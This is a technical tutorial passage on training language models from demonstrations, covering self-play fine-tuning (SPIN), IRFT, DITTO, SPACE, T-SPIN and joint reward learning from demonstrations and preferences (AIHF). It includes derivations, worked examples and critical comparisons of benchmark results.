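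The researchers also tested the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the higher score to the better of two answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| RewardBench category | SFT model | Reward model, round 1 | Reward model, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Chat Hard | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
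| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The weak baseline makes the method look better than it is. According to the tutorial, the baseline scores an answer by its log-probability under the SFT model, which penalises length and does worse than guessing on ordinary chat. Even so, the method's 80% on chat and 88% on reasoning are well above chance, and its only training labels came from assuming that UltraChat's answers were better than the model's own. On safety, the reward model trained on that assumption did no better than chance. UltraChat consists of general instruction-following dialogue, and the differences between its answers and a fine-tuned Mistral's evidently provide little information about which answers are safe.

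## Training the model directly against its own samples

RFT trains two networks, a reward model and a policy. If the policy's own log-ratio serves as the reward, as in DPO, only the policy needs training, and it can learn directly from pairs of one demonstration and one sample. According to Li and colleagues, this takes as much compute as one SFT run plus a round of generation. Several methods work this way, and they differ mainly in how often they draw new samples and what they use as a reference.

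### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues proposed the method that the others build on, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It runs in rounds. Each round starts from the previous version of the model, $\pi_t$:

1. Sample one answer $y'$ from $\pi_t$ for every prompt in the demonstration set.
2. Pair it with the demonstration $y$, which counts as the preferred answer.
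3. Train a new model $\pi_\theta$, starting from $\pi_t$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

4. Call the result $\pi_{t+1}$ and repeat.

Since $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Unlike in DPO, no human has labeled the non-preferred answer, and the reference model changes every round because it is the previous version of the model.

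Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. One player looks for a score $f$ that ranks demonstrations above samples, and an opponent looks for a policy whose answers score well, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. The opponent's best policy is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$, by the solution to the RLHF objective, so $f$ must equal $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ up to a constant. Restricting the first player to scores of this form lets a single network serve as both players, so one training run updates both. The logistic function $\ell$ limits how far training widens the gap between the scores of demonstrations and samples, as the log-sigmoid does for a separate reward model.

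One example prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration's answer is by bus, after a disclaimer about lacking current data, while the model's answer is that 55% of commuters use cars. SPIN treats the model's answer as worse only because the model wrote it, so nobody has to check which answer is true.

The main experiment used SPIN to train zephyr-7b-sft-full again on 50,000 of the UltraChat200k demonstrations already used in its SFT. Over successive rounds, the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the same dataset left the scores flat or lowered them. SPIN also came close to models trained on 62,000 additional preference pairs. Comparing demonstrations with samples evidently helped in a way that further imitation did not, which is odd because the log-likelihood gradients of a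 policy's own samples average to zero.

### What the sample does within a round

The loss itself explains most of this. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Write $\Delta$ for the quantity inside $\ell$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\big)\Big].$$

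At the start of a round $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so both log-ratios are zero, $\Delta = 0$ for every pair, and every pair has the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The samples come from the very model in training, so their gradients average to zero, and what remains is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

This is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\lambda/2$. The first step of each round is therefore an SFT step on average, and the samples contribute only noise.

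They begin to matter once the policy has moved away from the version that produced them. While $\Delta$ is still small, $\ell$ is nearly a straight line and the loss is approximately

$$\text{constant} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^E\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\Big].$$

The first divergence is the SFT objective, which pulls the policy towards the demonstrations. The second is subtracted, so it pushes the policy away from its previous version. At the start of the round, the second divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is also zero, so there is no push at first, but it grows as the policy moves.

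SFT also lowers the probability of alternatives, but that effect fades as they become rare. In the example of the student's email, the polite answer is the demonstration, and we can assume that the policy has one adjustable score per answer. The previous version gave the polite answer probability 0.2, the rude one 0.3 and the one without a deadline 0.5. Training has since brought these to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. SFT now lowers the score of the answer without a deadline in proportion to its current probability, 0.1. SPIN lowers it in proportion to its old probability, 0.5, multiplied by the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that weight is about 0.43, and SPIN's push is roughly four times that of an SFT run whose first step was the same size. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight drops to 0.05 and the push is only half as strong as SFT's. So with a small $\lambda$, SPIN keeps lowering the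 scores of answers that the old model used to give, long after SFT's effect on them has faded. This is a plausible reason for SPIN to make progress on data where further SFT no longer helps.

### The demonstrations as destination and ceiling

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the implicit reward at the end of a round would equal $\log(\pi^E/\pi_t)$ up to a constant, as it does for a separate reward model trained with the same loss. The new policy would then be

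$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^E(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

This leaves the policy unchanged only if $\pi_t = \pi^E$. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result, that the objective reaches its global optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. SPIN's only information about quality is the assumption that demonstrations are better than samples, so once a model reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, including their mistakes, SPIN cannot improve it further.

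Whether the rounds bring the model to the expert's distribution depends on $\lambda$. By the formula above, each exact round multiplies the log-ratio between the model and the expert by $1 - 1/\lambda$, apart from a normalising constant. With $\lambda = 1$ the model matches the expert after one round, and with $\lambda = 2$ the log-ratio halves each round. With $\lambda$ below 1/2 the log-ratio changes sign and grows. In the earlier example, the expert gave three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model started from equal probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the model overshoots the expert in the first round, reaching 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The first answer is now more common among the samples than among the demonstrations, so it loses probability in the next round. The model returns exactly to equal probabilities and would alternate between these two distributions forever.

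In practice, rounds stop far short of the exact optimum, which hides this behaviour. The behaviour still suggests caution about the ceiling, which applies only to where the process settles. A model on its way past the demonstrators could outscore them on a benchmark for a round or two if the benchmark happens to reward their distinctive habits.

### Resampling more often

Li and colleagues, who introduced RFT, derived nearly the same algorithm as SPIN from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) substitutes the policy's log-ratio into the IRL gradient and passes the gap between demonstration and sample through the log-sigmoid. It draws new samples $T$ times during training and makes $K$ updates between draws. Setting $T = 1$ gives one round of SPIN, and larger $T$ corresponds to more rounds.

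The IRL gradient requires samples from the current policy, which stale samples only approximate, so there is a reason to resample often. But if the reference resets with each new draw, as in SPIN, resampling after every update makes every update the first step of a round, and the method becomes SFT with extra noise. Staleness separates SPIN from SFT, so there is no reason to expect that reducing it always helps.

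Li and colleagues tested several schedules on zephyr-7b-sft-full, again with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. Grouping the results by amount of training makes the schedules easier to compare.

| Passes over the data | Times sampled | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 59.48 |
| 2 | 1 (SPIN, first round) | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN, second round) | 61.02 |
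| 4 | 10 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 60.25 |

The best IRFT run beat SPIN's second round by 0.01 points, which is too little to show which schedule is better. One more correct answer on GSM8K, a benchmark of a little over 1,000 school mathematics problems, would raise the six-benchmark average by more than that. Li and colleagues recommend sampling five times and write that its average stands out, but it is lower than that of SPIN's second round, which had twice as much training. At equal training, it leads SPIN by 0.39 points, and sampling eight times does worse than sampling once. Because the table has one run per schedule and no error bars, it doesn't support a ranking of schedules, though it does support the claim that training on demonstration–sample pairs helped this model by up to about 1.5 points. On the smaller Pythia-1.4b, every schedule ended within half a point of the starting model's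 37.27.

The starting scores also indicate how uncertain these results are. Chen and colleagues measured 58.14 for zephyr-7b-sft-full on this leaderboard, while Li and colleagues measured 59.48 for the same model, presumably with different evaluation settings. The difference of 1.34 is nearly as large as the gain from two rounds of SPIN in the table.

### A ranking from a handful of demonstrations

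SPIN and IRFT use tens of thousands of demonstrations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, consider a person who wants a model to write in their own style and can supply fewer than ten. Their method, DITTO, begins with a short SFT run on those few texts. It then alternates between sampling many answers to the same prompts and updating the policy with the DPO loss, and it keeps every batch of samples it has drawn. If $\mathcal{D}_t$ holds the samples from version $t$ of the model, DITTO assumes the ranking

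$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}} \succeq \mathcal{D}_t \succeq \mathcal{D}_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq \mathcal{D}_0.$$

In each DITTO training batch, 70% of the pairs rank a demonstration above a current sample, 20% rank a demonstration above an older sample, and 10% rank a newer sample above an older one. The last type of comparison is new. Using only comparisons with the demonstrations would lower the probability of everything except a few texts, which makes overfitting more likely. Ranking newer samples above older ones lowers the probability of old samples more than recent ones, so the implicit reward rises gradually towards the demonstrations. DITTO also keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout training so that the policy can't drift far from where it began.

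On Mistral 7B, with emails, blog posts and news articles by particular authors, DITTO's average win rate was 11 percentage points higher than SFT's and 20.2 points higher than SPIN's, so SPIN did worse than plain SFT with so few demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues also asked 16 people to edit emails drafted by GPT-4 and trained on the edited versions. In this study, DITTO beat SFT by 12 points and prompting with the participants' own prompts by 27.9 points.

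The task suits the method because the aim is to write like a particular person, so the reward should detect who wrote a text. When the aim is better answers, a reward that detects only authorship is a defect. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the same ranking would help a general assistant.

Shaikh and colleagues also argue that DITTO can surpass its demonstrator, and they state a condition that guarantees it. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward $r$ under the KL penalty, and let $J(\pi)$ be the penalised objective. The condition on the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is

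$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] \;>\; \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

But every policy satisfies $J(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, and adding the penalty back to $J(\hat\pi)$ gives the expected reward of $\hat\pi$. The condition therefore rearranges to the conclusion, $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r]$, and gives no independent reason to think that DITTO will satisfy it. The set-up also defines the expert as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no policy can exceed the expert's.

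Even if the demonstrator is fallible, comparisons between versions of the model could help it surpass the demonstrations, because they indicate a direction of improvement if each version is better than the last. Shaikh and colleagues don't guarantee that the versions improve, but they report that they usually did.

### Why later rounds can go wrong

In two later studies, SPIN did not keep improving from round to round. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran it for five rounds and found that average scores peaked and then slipped. The two papers are not independent, because they share several authors from Nanjing University and Alibaba, but *SPACE* cites earlier reports of the same problem.

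According to both papers, the problem is that the loss depends on the gap between the demonstration and the model's sample. If the model improves until the two are identical, the log-ratios cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the parameters are. They argue that any policy would then be optimal, so training could drift to any of them.

This claim is too strong as stated. A model that matches the demonstrators' distribution draws its own answers from that distribution rather than reproducing each demonstration word for word. The two answers in each pair are then interchangeable, so the average of $\Delta$ is zero for any $\pi_\theta$. Since $\ell$ is convex, the average loss cannot fall below $\ell(0) = \log 2$, and it reaches that value only if $\Delta$ is zero for every pair, which requires $\pi_\theta = \pi_t$. With unlimited data, moving away from the demonstrators' distribution would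 raise the loss.

The practical concern still holds in a weaker form, because the loss is uninformative when the model's distribution nearly matches that of the demonstrations, even though it isn't constant. The gradients of individual pairs cancel only on average. Training uses one demonstration and one sample for each prompt, so it can lower the loss by fitting accidental differences between two equally good answers.

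A loss that depends only on the gap between two answers also doesn't fix how probable either answer is. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data, as in the counterexample to DPO that Zeng and colleagues reproduce. Wang and colleagues observed a fall in both during SPIN's first round in the *SPACE* experiments. The implicit reward of the demonstrations went down, and the margin over the samples kept widening only because the samples' reward went down faster.

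A demonstration can have a higher implicit reward than the model's own sample and still be less probable, because the reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the previous version of the model. Suppose the previous version gave the demonstration a probability of 0.001 and its own sample 0.1, and the new version gives them 0.002 and 0.05. The demonstration now has the higher reward, but the model is 25 times as likely to write the sample. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues found this mismatch in nearly half of the examples during SPIN's second round. In the second and third rounds, the demonstrations also had a lower average log-likelihood than the samples.

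That last comparison is weaker evidence against SPIN than it looks, because a model's samples are by construction text to which it gives high probability, and an expert's text often isn't. Still, the two averages should be equal for a model that has matched its demonstrators, so the reversal does show that SPIN's model had not yet matched them.

### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE keeps the previous version as its reference but gives up the gap. It borrows noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns an unknown distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from those of a known one. Here the demonstrations come from the unknown distribution and the model's own samples from the known one. With $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_t(y|x)$ and equal numbers of each, the loss is

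$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)) + \log\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y'))\big].$$

Each answer has its own term, so the loss always penalizes a fall in the demonstration's reward, whatever happens to the sample. The target of each round is also the demonstrators' distribution itself, with no exponent to cause overshooting. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact minimum is $\pi^E$ and that a model that reaches it stays there. SPIN also stays there in the ideal case, by the convexity argument above, so the second result doesn't really distinguish the methods. The first step of a round is again half an SFT step on average, because all rewards start at zero.

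Wang and colleagues tracked rewards over three rounds of training. The demonstrations' reward rose during the first round and then hovered around zero, while the samples' reward fell in every round. They also found that using new samples in the second round helped. Extra passes over the first round's samples improved the model for a while, but its score levelled off below what the second round reached with new samples.

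Drawing more samples from the model per prompt had little lasting benefit. With one, three and seven samples for each demonstration, Mistral-7B's average score after the first round was 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06, respectively. By the third round, the three versions were within 0.1 of one another, and the version with seven samples took more than four times as long per round.

### Adding a third answer

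T-SPIN, the method of *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, drops the reference model and adds an answer $y_0$ from the starting model, generated once and reused in every round. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}\right) + w\,\ell\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0|x)}\right)\right],$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and with $w = 0$ in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ have the same source, and $0.1$ afterwards. The implicit reward is now the log-probability itself, so reward and probability can't disagree. The extra term is meant to keep training informative when $y'$ has become as good as $y$, since both should still be better than $y_0$.

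The paper illustrates the improvement with a request for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The starting model replied with ten questions, beginning with the organisation's name. From the third round on, the model wrote a proper letter. Like DITTO's ranking of versions, the comparison between $y'$ and $y_0$ assumes that later is better, and nothing in the method checks this.

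Because T-SPIN drops the reference, training can move the model away from the demonstrators' distribution even after the model has matched it. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the expert gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model already does the same. The demonstration and the sample then come from the same distribution, so in pairs where they differ, each answer is preferred equally often. SPIN's loss is lowest if the model stays where it is. The first term of T-SPIN's loss compares raw probabilities, so it is lowest when each answer has probability 0.5, and the small second term does not generally restore the match. T-SPIN therefore has to rely on short training runs to keep the policy sensible.

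Both changes appeared to help in the experiments. On Zephyr, the full method averaged 42.56 after the second round and 43.47 after the fifth, compared with 39.45 and 41.79 without the third answer. Restoring the reference while keeping all three answers lowered the average in every round.

### Scores over five rounds

Both papers used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and averaged scores over ten benchmarks. Only eight of the benchmarks are the same, so scores can be compared within each paper but not between the two. Zephyr is zephyr-7b-sft-full, and Mistral is the pretrained Mistral-7B.

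| Paper and starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE*, Zephyr | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| *SPACE*, Zephyr | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
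| *Triplets*, Zephyr | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| *Triplets*, Mistral | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| *Triplets*, Mistral | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

SPACE and T-SPIN improved both models in every round. SPIN gained two or three points on Zephyr, then lost up to one point. On Mistral, which had not had SFT, the average was almost unchanged after five rounds of SPIN.

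SPIN's decline on Zephyr could be noise. Both papers report running SPIN on Zephyr with much the same set-up, and their scores on the eight shared benchmarks match exactly after the third round but differ after every other round. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, the score after the fifth round is 11.75 in one paper and 22.88 in the other. That difference alone moves a ten-benchmark average by 1.1 points, which is more than SPIN's whole decline on Zephyr in either paper. "Unstable" may therefore describe SPIN's later rounds better than "deteriorating".

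The new methods' advantage over SPIN holds up better, except for SPACE on Zephyr. T-SPIN finished more than two points above SPIN's best round on each model, and SPACE finished three points above it on Mistral. On Zephyr, SPACE finished only 0.75 points above it, so stopping SPIN after three rounds would have done about as well.

Both papers also claim that their methods need fewer demonstrations than SFT. On Zephyr, T-SPIN reached 42.56 in two rounds with 50,000 demonstrations, while SFT reached 42.01 with 200,000. But zephyr-7b-sft-full had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, so T-SPIN did not really use only a quarter of the data. The comparison on Mistral is fairer. SFT on the full dataset scored 44.17 there, and T-SPIN overtook it only in the fourth round. SPACE overtook SFT on Mistral within two rounds, using 50,000 demonstrations against as many as 200,000. Each round took about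 four hours on eight H100 GPUs, mostly for training rather than sampling, so a developer who uses fewer demonstrations this way needs more computation.

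## Fitting one reward to demonstrations and preferences together

Self-play fine-tuning and similar methods learn only from demonstrations. A developer who also has labelled preference pairs normally uses them in a later stage, so the demonstrations determine the starting policy and the preferences determine the reward. Alternatively, the developer can fit one reward to both datasets at once. Unlike labelled pairs, demonstrations don't include a rejected answer, so a joint fit still needs the model's own samples.

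### Origins in games and robotics

The joint approach began in control problems, where a program plays a game or moves a robot. *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined expert demonstrations with human comparisons of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of actions. In their paper on joint learning, Li and colleagues review this work and report that combining demonstrations and preferences usually brought large gains over using either alone.

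Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) combined the two kinds of data on robots with a Bayesian method. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward and updates it as evidence arrives:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}) \;\propto\; P(r)\,P(\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}} \mid r)\,P(\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}} \mid r).$$

The formula multiplies the two likelihoods, so the order of the data doesn't matter, and a handful of observations changes the result less than a thousand would. However, both robotics methods required the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the researchers had chosen in advance. Distance from an obstacle is a usable feature for a robot, but nobody has a comparable list of features for good prose. Both methods also had to ask people new comparison questions during learning, which is expensive.

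### The AIHF objective

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) applies the idea to language models, using a neural reward model and a fixed set of comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations as *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*. The objective has two levels. At the upper level, the reward has to explain both datasets:

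$$\max_\phi\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

At the lower level, $\pi_\phi$ has to be the best policy for $r_\phi$ under the usual KL penalty. The demonstration term is the likelihood from inverse reinforcement learning, and the preference term is the ordinary reward-model objective.

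The weight $w_1$ balances the two terms. Because each term is an average over its own dataset, setting $w_1$ to the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons gives each demonstration and each comparison the same weight. The objective is then the logarithm of the Bayesian product above, without the prior $P(r)$ and divided by a constant. With $w_1 = 0$, the demonstrations no longer affect the reward, and the method reduces to RLHF, which fits a reward to preferences and then finds its best policy.

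The gradient also has two parts:

$$\frac{w_1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A step in this direction raises the rewards of demonstrations and preferred answers, and lowers those of the model's own samples and the answers that labellers rejected. The algorithm omits the factor $1/\beta$, which is equivalent to choosing a different $w_1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a weight of 1 in the algorithm corresponds to 0.1 in the objective.

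In the example of the student's email, the polite answer is both the demonstration and the preferred answer, and the rude one is the rejected answer. Suppose the model's sample is the courteous email with no deadline, each answer has its own reward starting at zero, and the algorithm's weight is 1. The demonstration and the sample form a pair that contributes +1 to the polite answer and −1 to the sample. The labelled pair contributes half as much, because $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, which is +0.5 to the polite answer and −0.5 to the rude one. After one step of size 1, the rewards are 1.5 for the polite answer, −1 for the sample and −0.5 for the rude answer. The labelled pair alone would not have directly lowered the reward for the email with no deadline.

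A labelled pair's weight falls as the reward learns to order the pair correctly, and is about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. A demonstration–sample pair, by contrast, keeps its full weight whatever its margin, and its influence ends only when the policy's samples match the demonstrations on average. Late in training, the demonstrations may therefore have more influence than $w_1$ suggests.

Labelled pairs also only partly protect against the authorship shortcut, in which the reward model learns to recognise who wrote an answer. If the expert always closes with "Kind regards" and no labelled answer contains that phrase, the model can reward the phrase without predicting any label less accurately. The labels would correct this only if the phrase also appeared in answers that labellers rejected.

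### The alternating algorithm

Finding the best policy again after every change to the reward would be far too slow. Li and colleagues instead alternate between small updates. Each of the $K$ rounds has four steps:

1. Improve the policy against the current reward with reinforcement learning, such as PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration from the dataset and sample an answer from the improved policy.
3. Draw a labelled preference pair.
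4. Add the two parts of the gradient, with weight $w_1$ on the demonstration part, and update the reward model.

They prove a convergence theorem for reward steps of size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Averaged over the rounds, the largest difference in log-probability between the policy and the best policy for the current reward falls to the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$, as does the average squared length of the objective's gradient. The policy therefore approaches the best one for the changing reward, even though no round fully solves the reinforcement learning problem, and the reward approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the fit.

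Such a point may not be the best fit, and a reward that fits both datasets well can still incorrectly score answers unlike any in them. Convergence is also slow, since halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The proof relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models. In place of PPO, it uses an exact policy update that requires the long-run value of every action in every state. Its constants include the square root of the number of states times the number of actions, and the number of states is enormous because each state is a prompt plus the text written so far. The proof also assumes that the process can return to any state from any other, which is impossible when the text only gets longer. The theorem is good evidence that the alternating scheme is sound in small control problems, but for language models it is closer to an analogy, and the main support has to come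 from experiments.

### Adding rewards and pooling counts

The main theoretical argument for AIHF is a calculation for a prompt with a finite set of answers, each with its own adjustable reward. Li and colleagues assume that people choose answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$, whether writing a demonstration or comparing two answers.

Suppose that $n_i$ of the $N$ demonstrations give answer $i$. SFT then gives it probability $n_i/N$. One can describe the same policy with an implicit reward, $R_D(i) = \beta\log(n_i/N)$. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons gives a second reward, $R_P$. RLHF multiplies the SFT probabilities by $e^{R_P/\beta}$ and rescales them, so

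$$\pi_{\text{staged}}(i) \;\propto\; \frac{n_i}{N}\,e^{R_P(i)/\beta} \;=\; e^{(R_D(i) + R_P(i))/\beta}.$$

Staged training therefore adds two rewards, each fitted to one dataset without using the other. The sum does not show how much data went into each reward.

For the joint fit, let $c_i$ be the number of comparisons that answer $i$ won and $m_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Weight every human choice equally and set the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero:

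$$n_i + c_i \;=\; \pi_i N + \sum_{j\neq i} m_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The left side is the number of times people chose answer $i$ in either dataset. The right side is the number of times the fitted policy predicts they would choose it. The joint fit makes the two sides equal for every answer.

With two answers, A and B, the two probabilities sum to one and the condition simplifies to

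$$\pi_A = \frac{n_A + c_A}{N + M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The joint fit just pools the counts.

Suppose that experts wrote A 90 times and B 10 times, and that A won 3 of 10 comparisons against B. The demonstrations give A odds of 9 to 1, and the comparisons give it odds of 3 to 7. Staged training multiplies the odds, which gives 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.79 for A. The joint fit adds the counts, which gives 93 out of 110, or 0.85.

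| Comparisons won by A | Comparisons won by B | Staged: probability of A | Joint: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If there are only two comparisons and A loses both, the staged fit gives A a probability of zero. The likelihood of those two labels keeps rising as A's reward falls, so the best-fitting reward for A is minus infinity, and 90 demonstrations can't change that. With a thousand comparisons in the same 3-to-7 ratio, the staged result stays at 0.79, while the joint result drops to 0.35 because comparisons now greatly outnumber demonstrations.

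The smaller dataset also adds most of the noise in the staged fit. Suppose A and B are equally good, and there are 100 demonstrations and 10 comparisons. The standard error of A's estimated log-odds is then about 0.66 for the staged fit, almost all of it from the comparisons, and 0.19 for the joint fit. Li and colleagues give an example in which experts split 50–50, so the true probability of each answer is 0.50, but one answer happens to win 6 of 10 comparisons. The staged policy gives that answer a probability of 0.60, and the joint policy gives it 0.51.

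### What the calculation assumes

The zero in the table depends on fitting the reward without regularisation, meaning without a penalty on extreme values. A common remedy is to add one imaginary win for each answer before fitting. A then has one win and B has three, and the staged probability rises from 0 to 0.75. Early stopping has a similar effect in practice. A neural reward model also generalises across prompts, so two unlucky labels on one prompt rarely determine the result.

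The calculation also uses the same $\beta$ for the labellers' noise and for the KL penalty. In an ordinary pipeline, developers fit the reward with plain Bradley–Terry and choose the penalty afterwards, which makes A's odds $9 \times (3/7)^{1/\beta}$. A's probability is then 0.89 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.002 at $\beta = 0.1$. So a developer with few comparisons can keep the model closer to the demonstrations by raising $\beta$, although the same value must suit both prompts with many relevant comparisons and prompts with hardly any.

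Whether 0.85 is a better result than 0.79 depends on the aim. The joint fit estimates how often people would choose A, and pooling all 110 choices is the efficient way to do so if everyone chooses by the same rule. RLHF instead optimises a policy for high reward. In the table's last row, both datasets favour A by 9 to 1, and staged training moves A to 0.99 because it counts the same opinion twice. 0.99 is wrong as an estimate, but a developer who wants the better answer nearly every time may well prefer it. The developer can also use a joint reward for this purpose by lowering $\beta$ after the fit.

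With three or more answers, the joint fit scales each comparison by a factor that depends on the policy, instead of simply pooling counts. Dividing the condition above by $\pi_i$ shows that the factor for a comparison between $i$ and $j$ is $1/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, which is the number of demonstrations needed, on average, to see either answer. If two answers together have probability 0.01, a comparison between them provides information that would otherwise take about 100 demonstrations. Comparisons are therefore an efficient way to learn about answers that experts seldom write. Li and colleagues also describe the joint policy as a weighted average of the demonstration-only and preference-only policies. This is exact for two answers but generally not for more, because the factors depend on the policy and differ between the separate and joint fits.

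Their larger example has 50 answers of nearly equal quality, with demonstrations for only 45 of them. SFT gives the other five zero probability, and RLHF cannot raise a probability of zero, so the staged policy never produces them. The joint fit recovers them from the comparisons. The example heavily favours the joint fit, because it has 245,000 comparisons (200 for each of the 1,225 pairs) and only 2,000 demonstrations. It also leaves the reference model out of the joint fit. A language model still gives every answer some probability after SFT, so the real problem would be very rare answers, which RLHF can still make more common.

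Leaving out the reference model also affects the main example. In practice, AIHF starts from a model already trained with SFT and penalises movement away from it. Suppose that model gives A a probability of 0.90 because it learned from the same 90 and 10 demonstrations, and the comparisons still constrain only the reward. The joint fit at $\beta = 1$ then gives A about 0.88 instead of 0.85, because the demonstrations count twice, through the reference model and through the likelihood.

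### When demonstrators and labellers disagree

The worked example is hard to reconcile with the assumption of one choice rule. If A had the fitted 85% chance of winning each comparison, it would win three or fewer in only about one of every 6,000 sets of ten comparisons. A more natural reading is that the people who wrote the demonstrations and the people who compared answers wanted different things. The experts might value thoroughness, while the labellers favour short answers.

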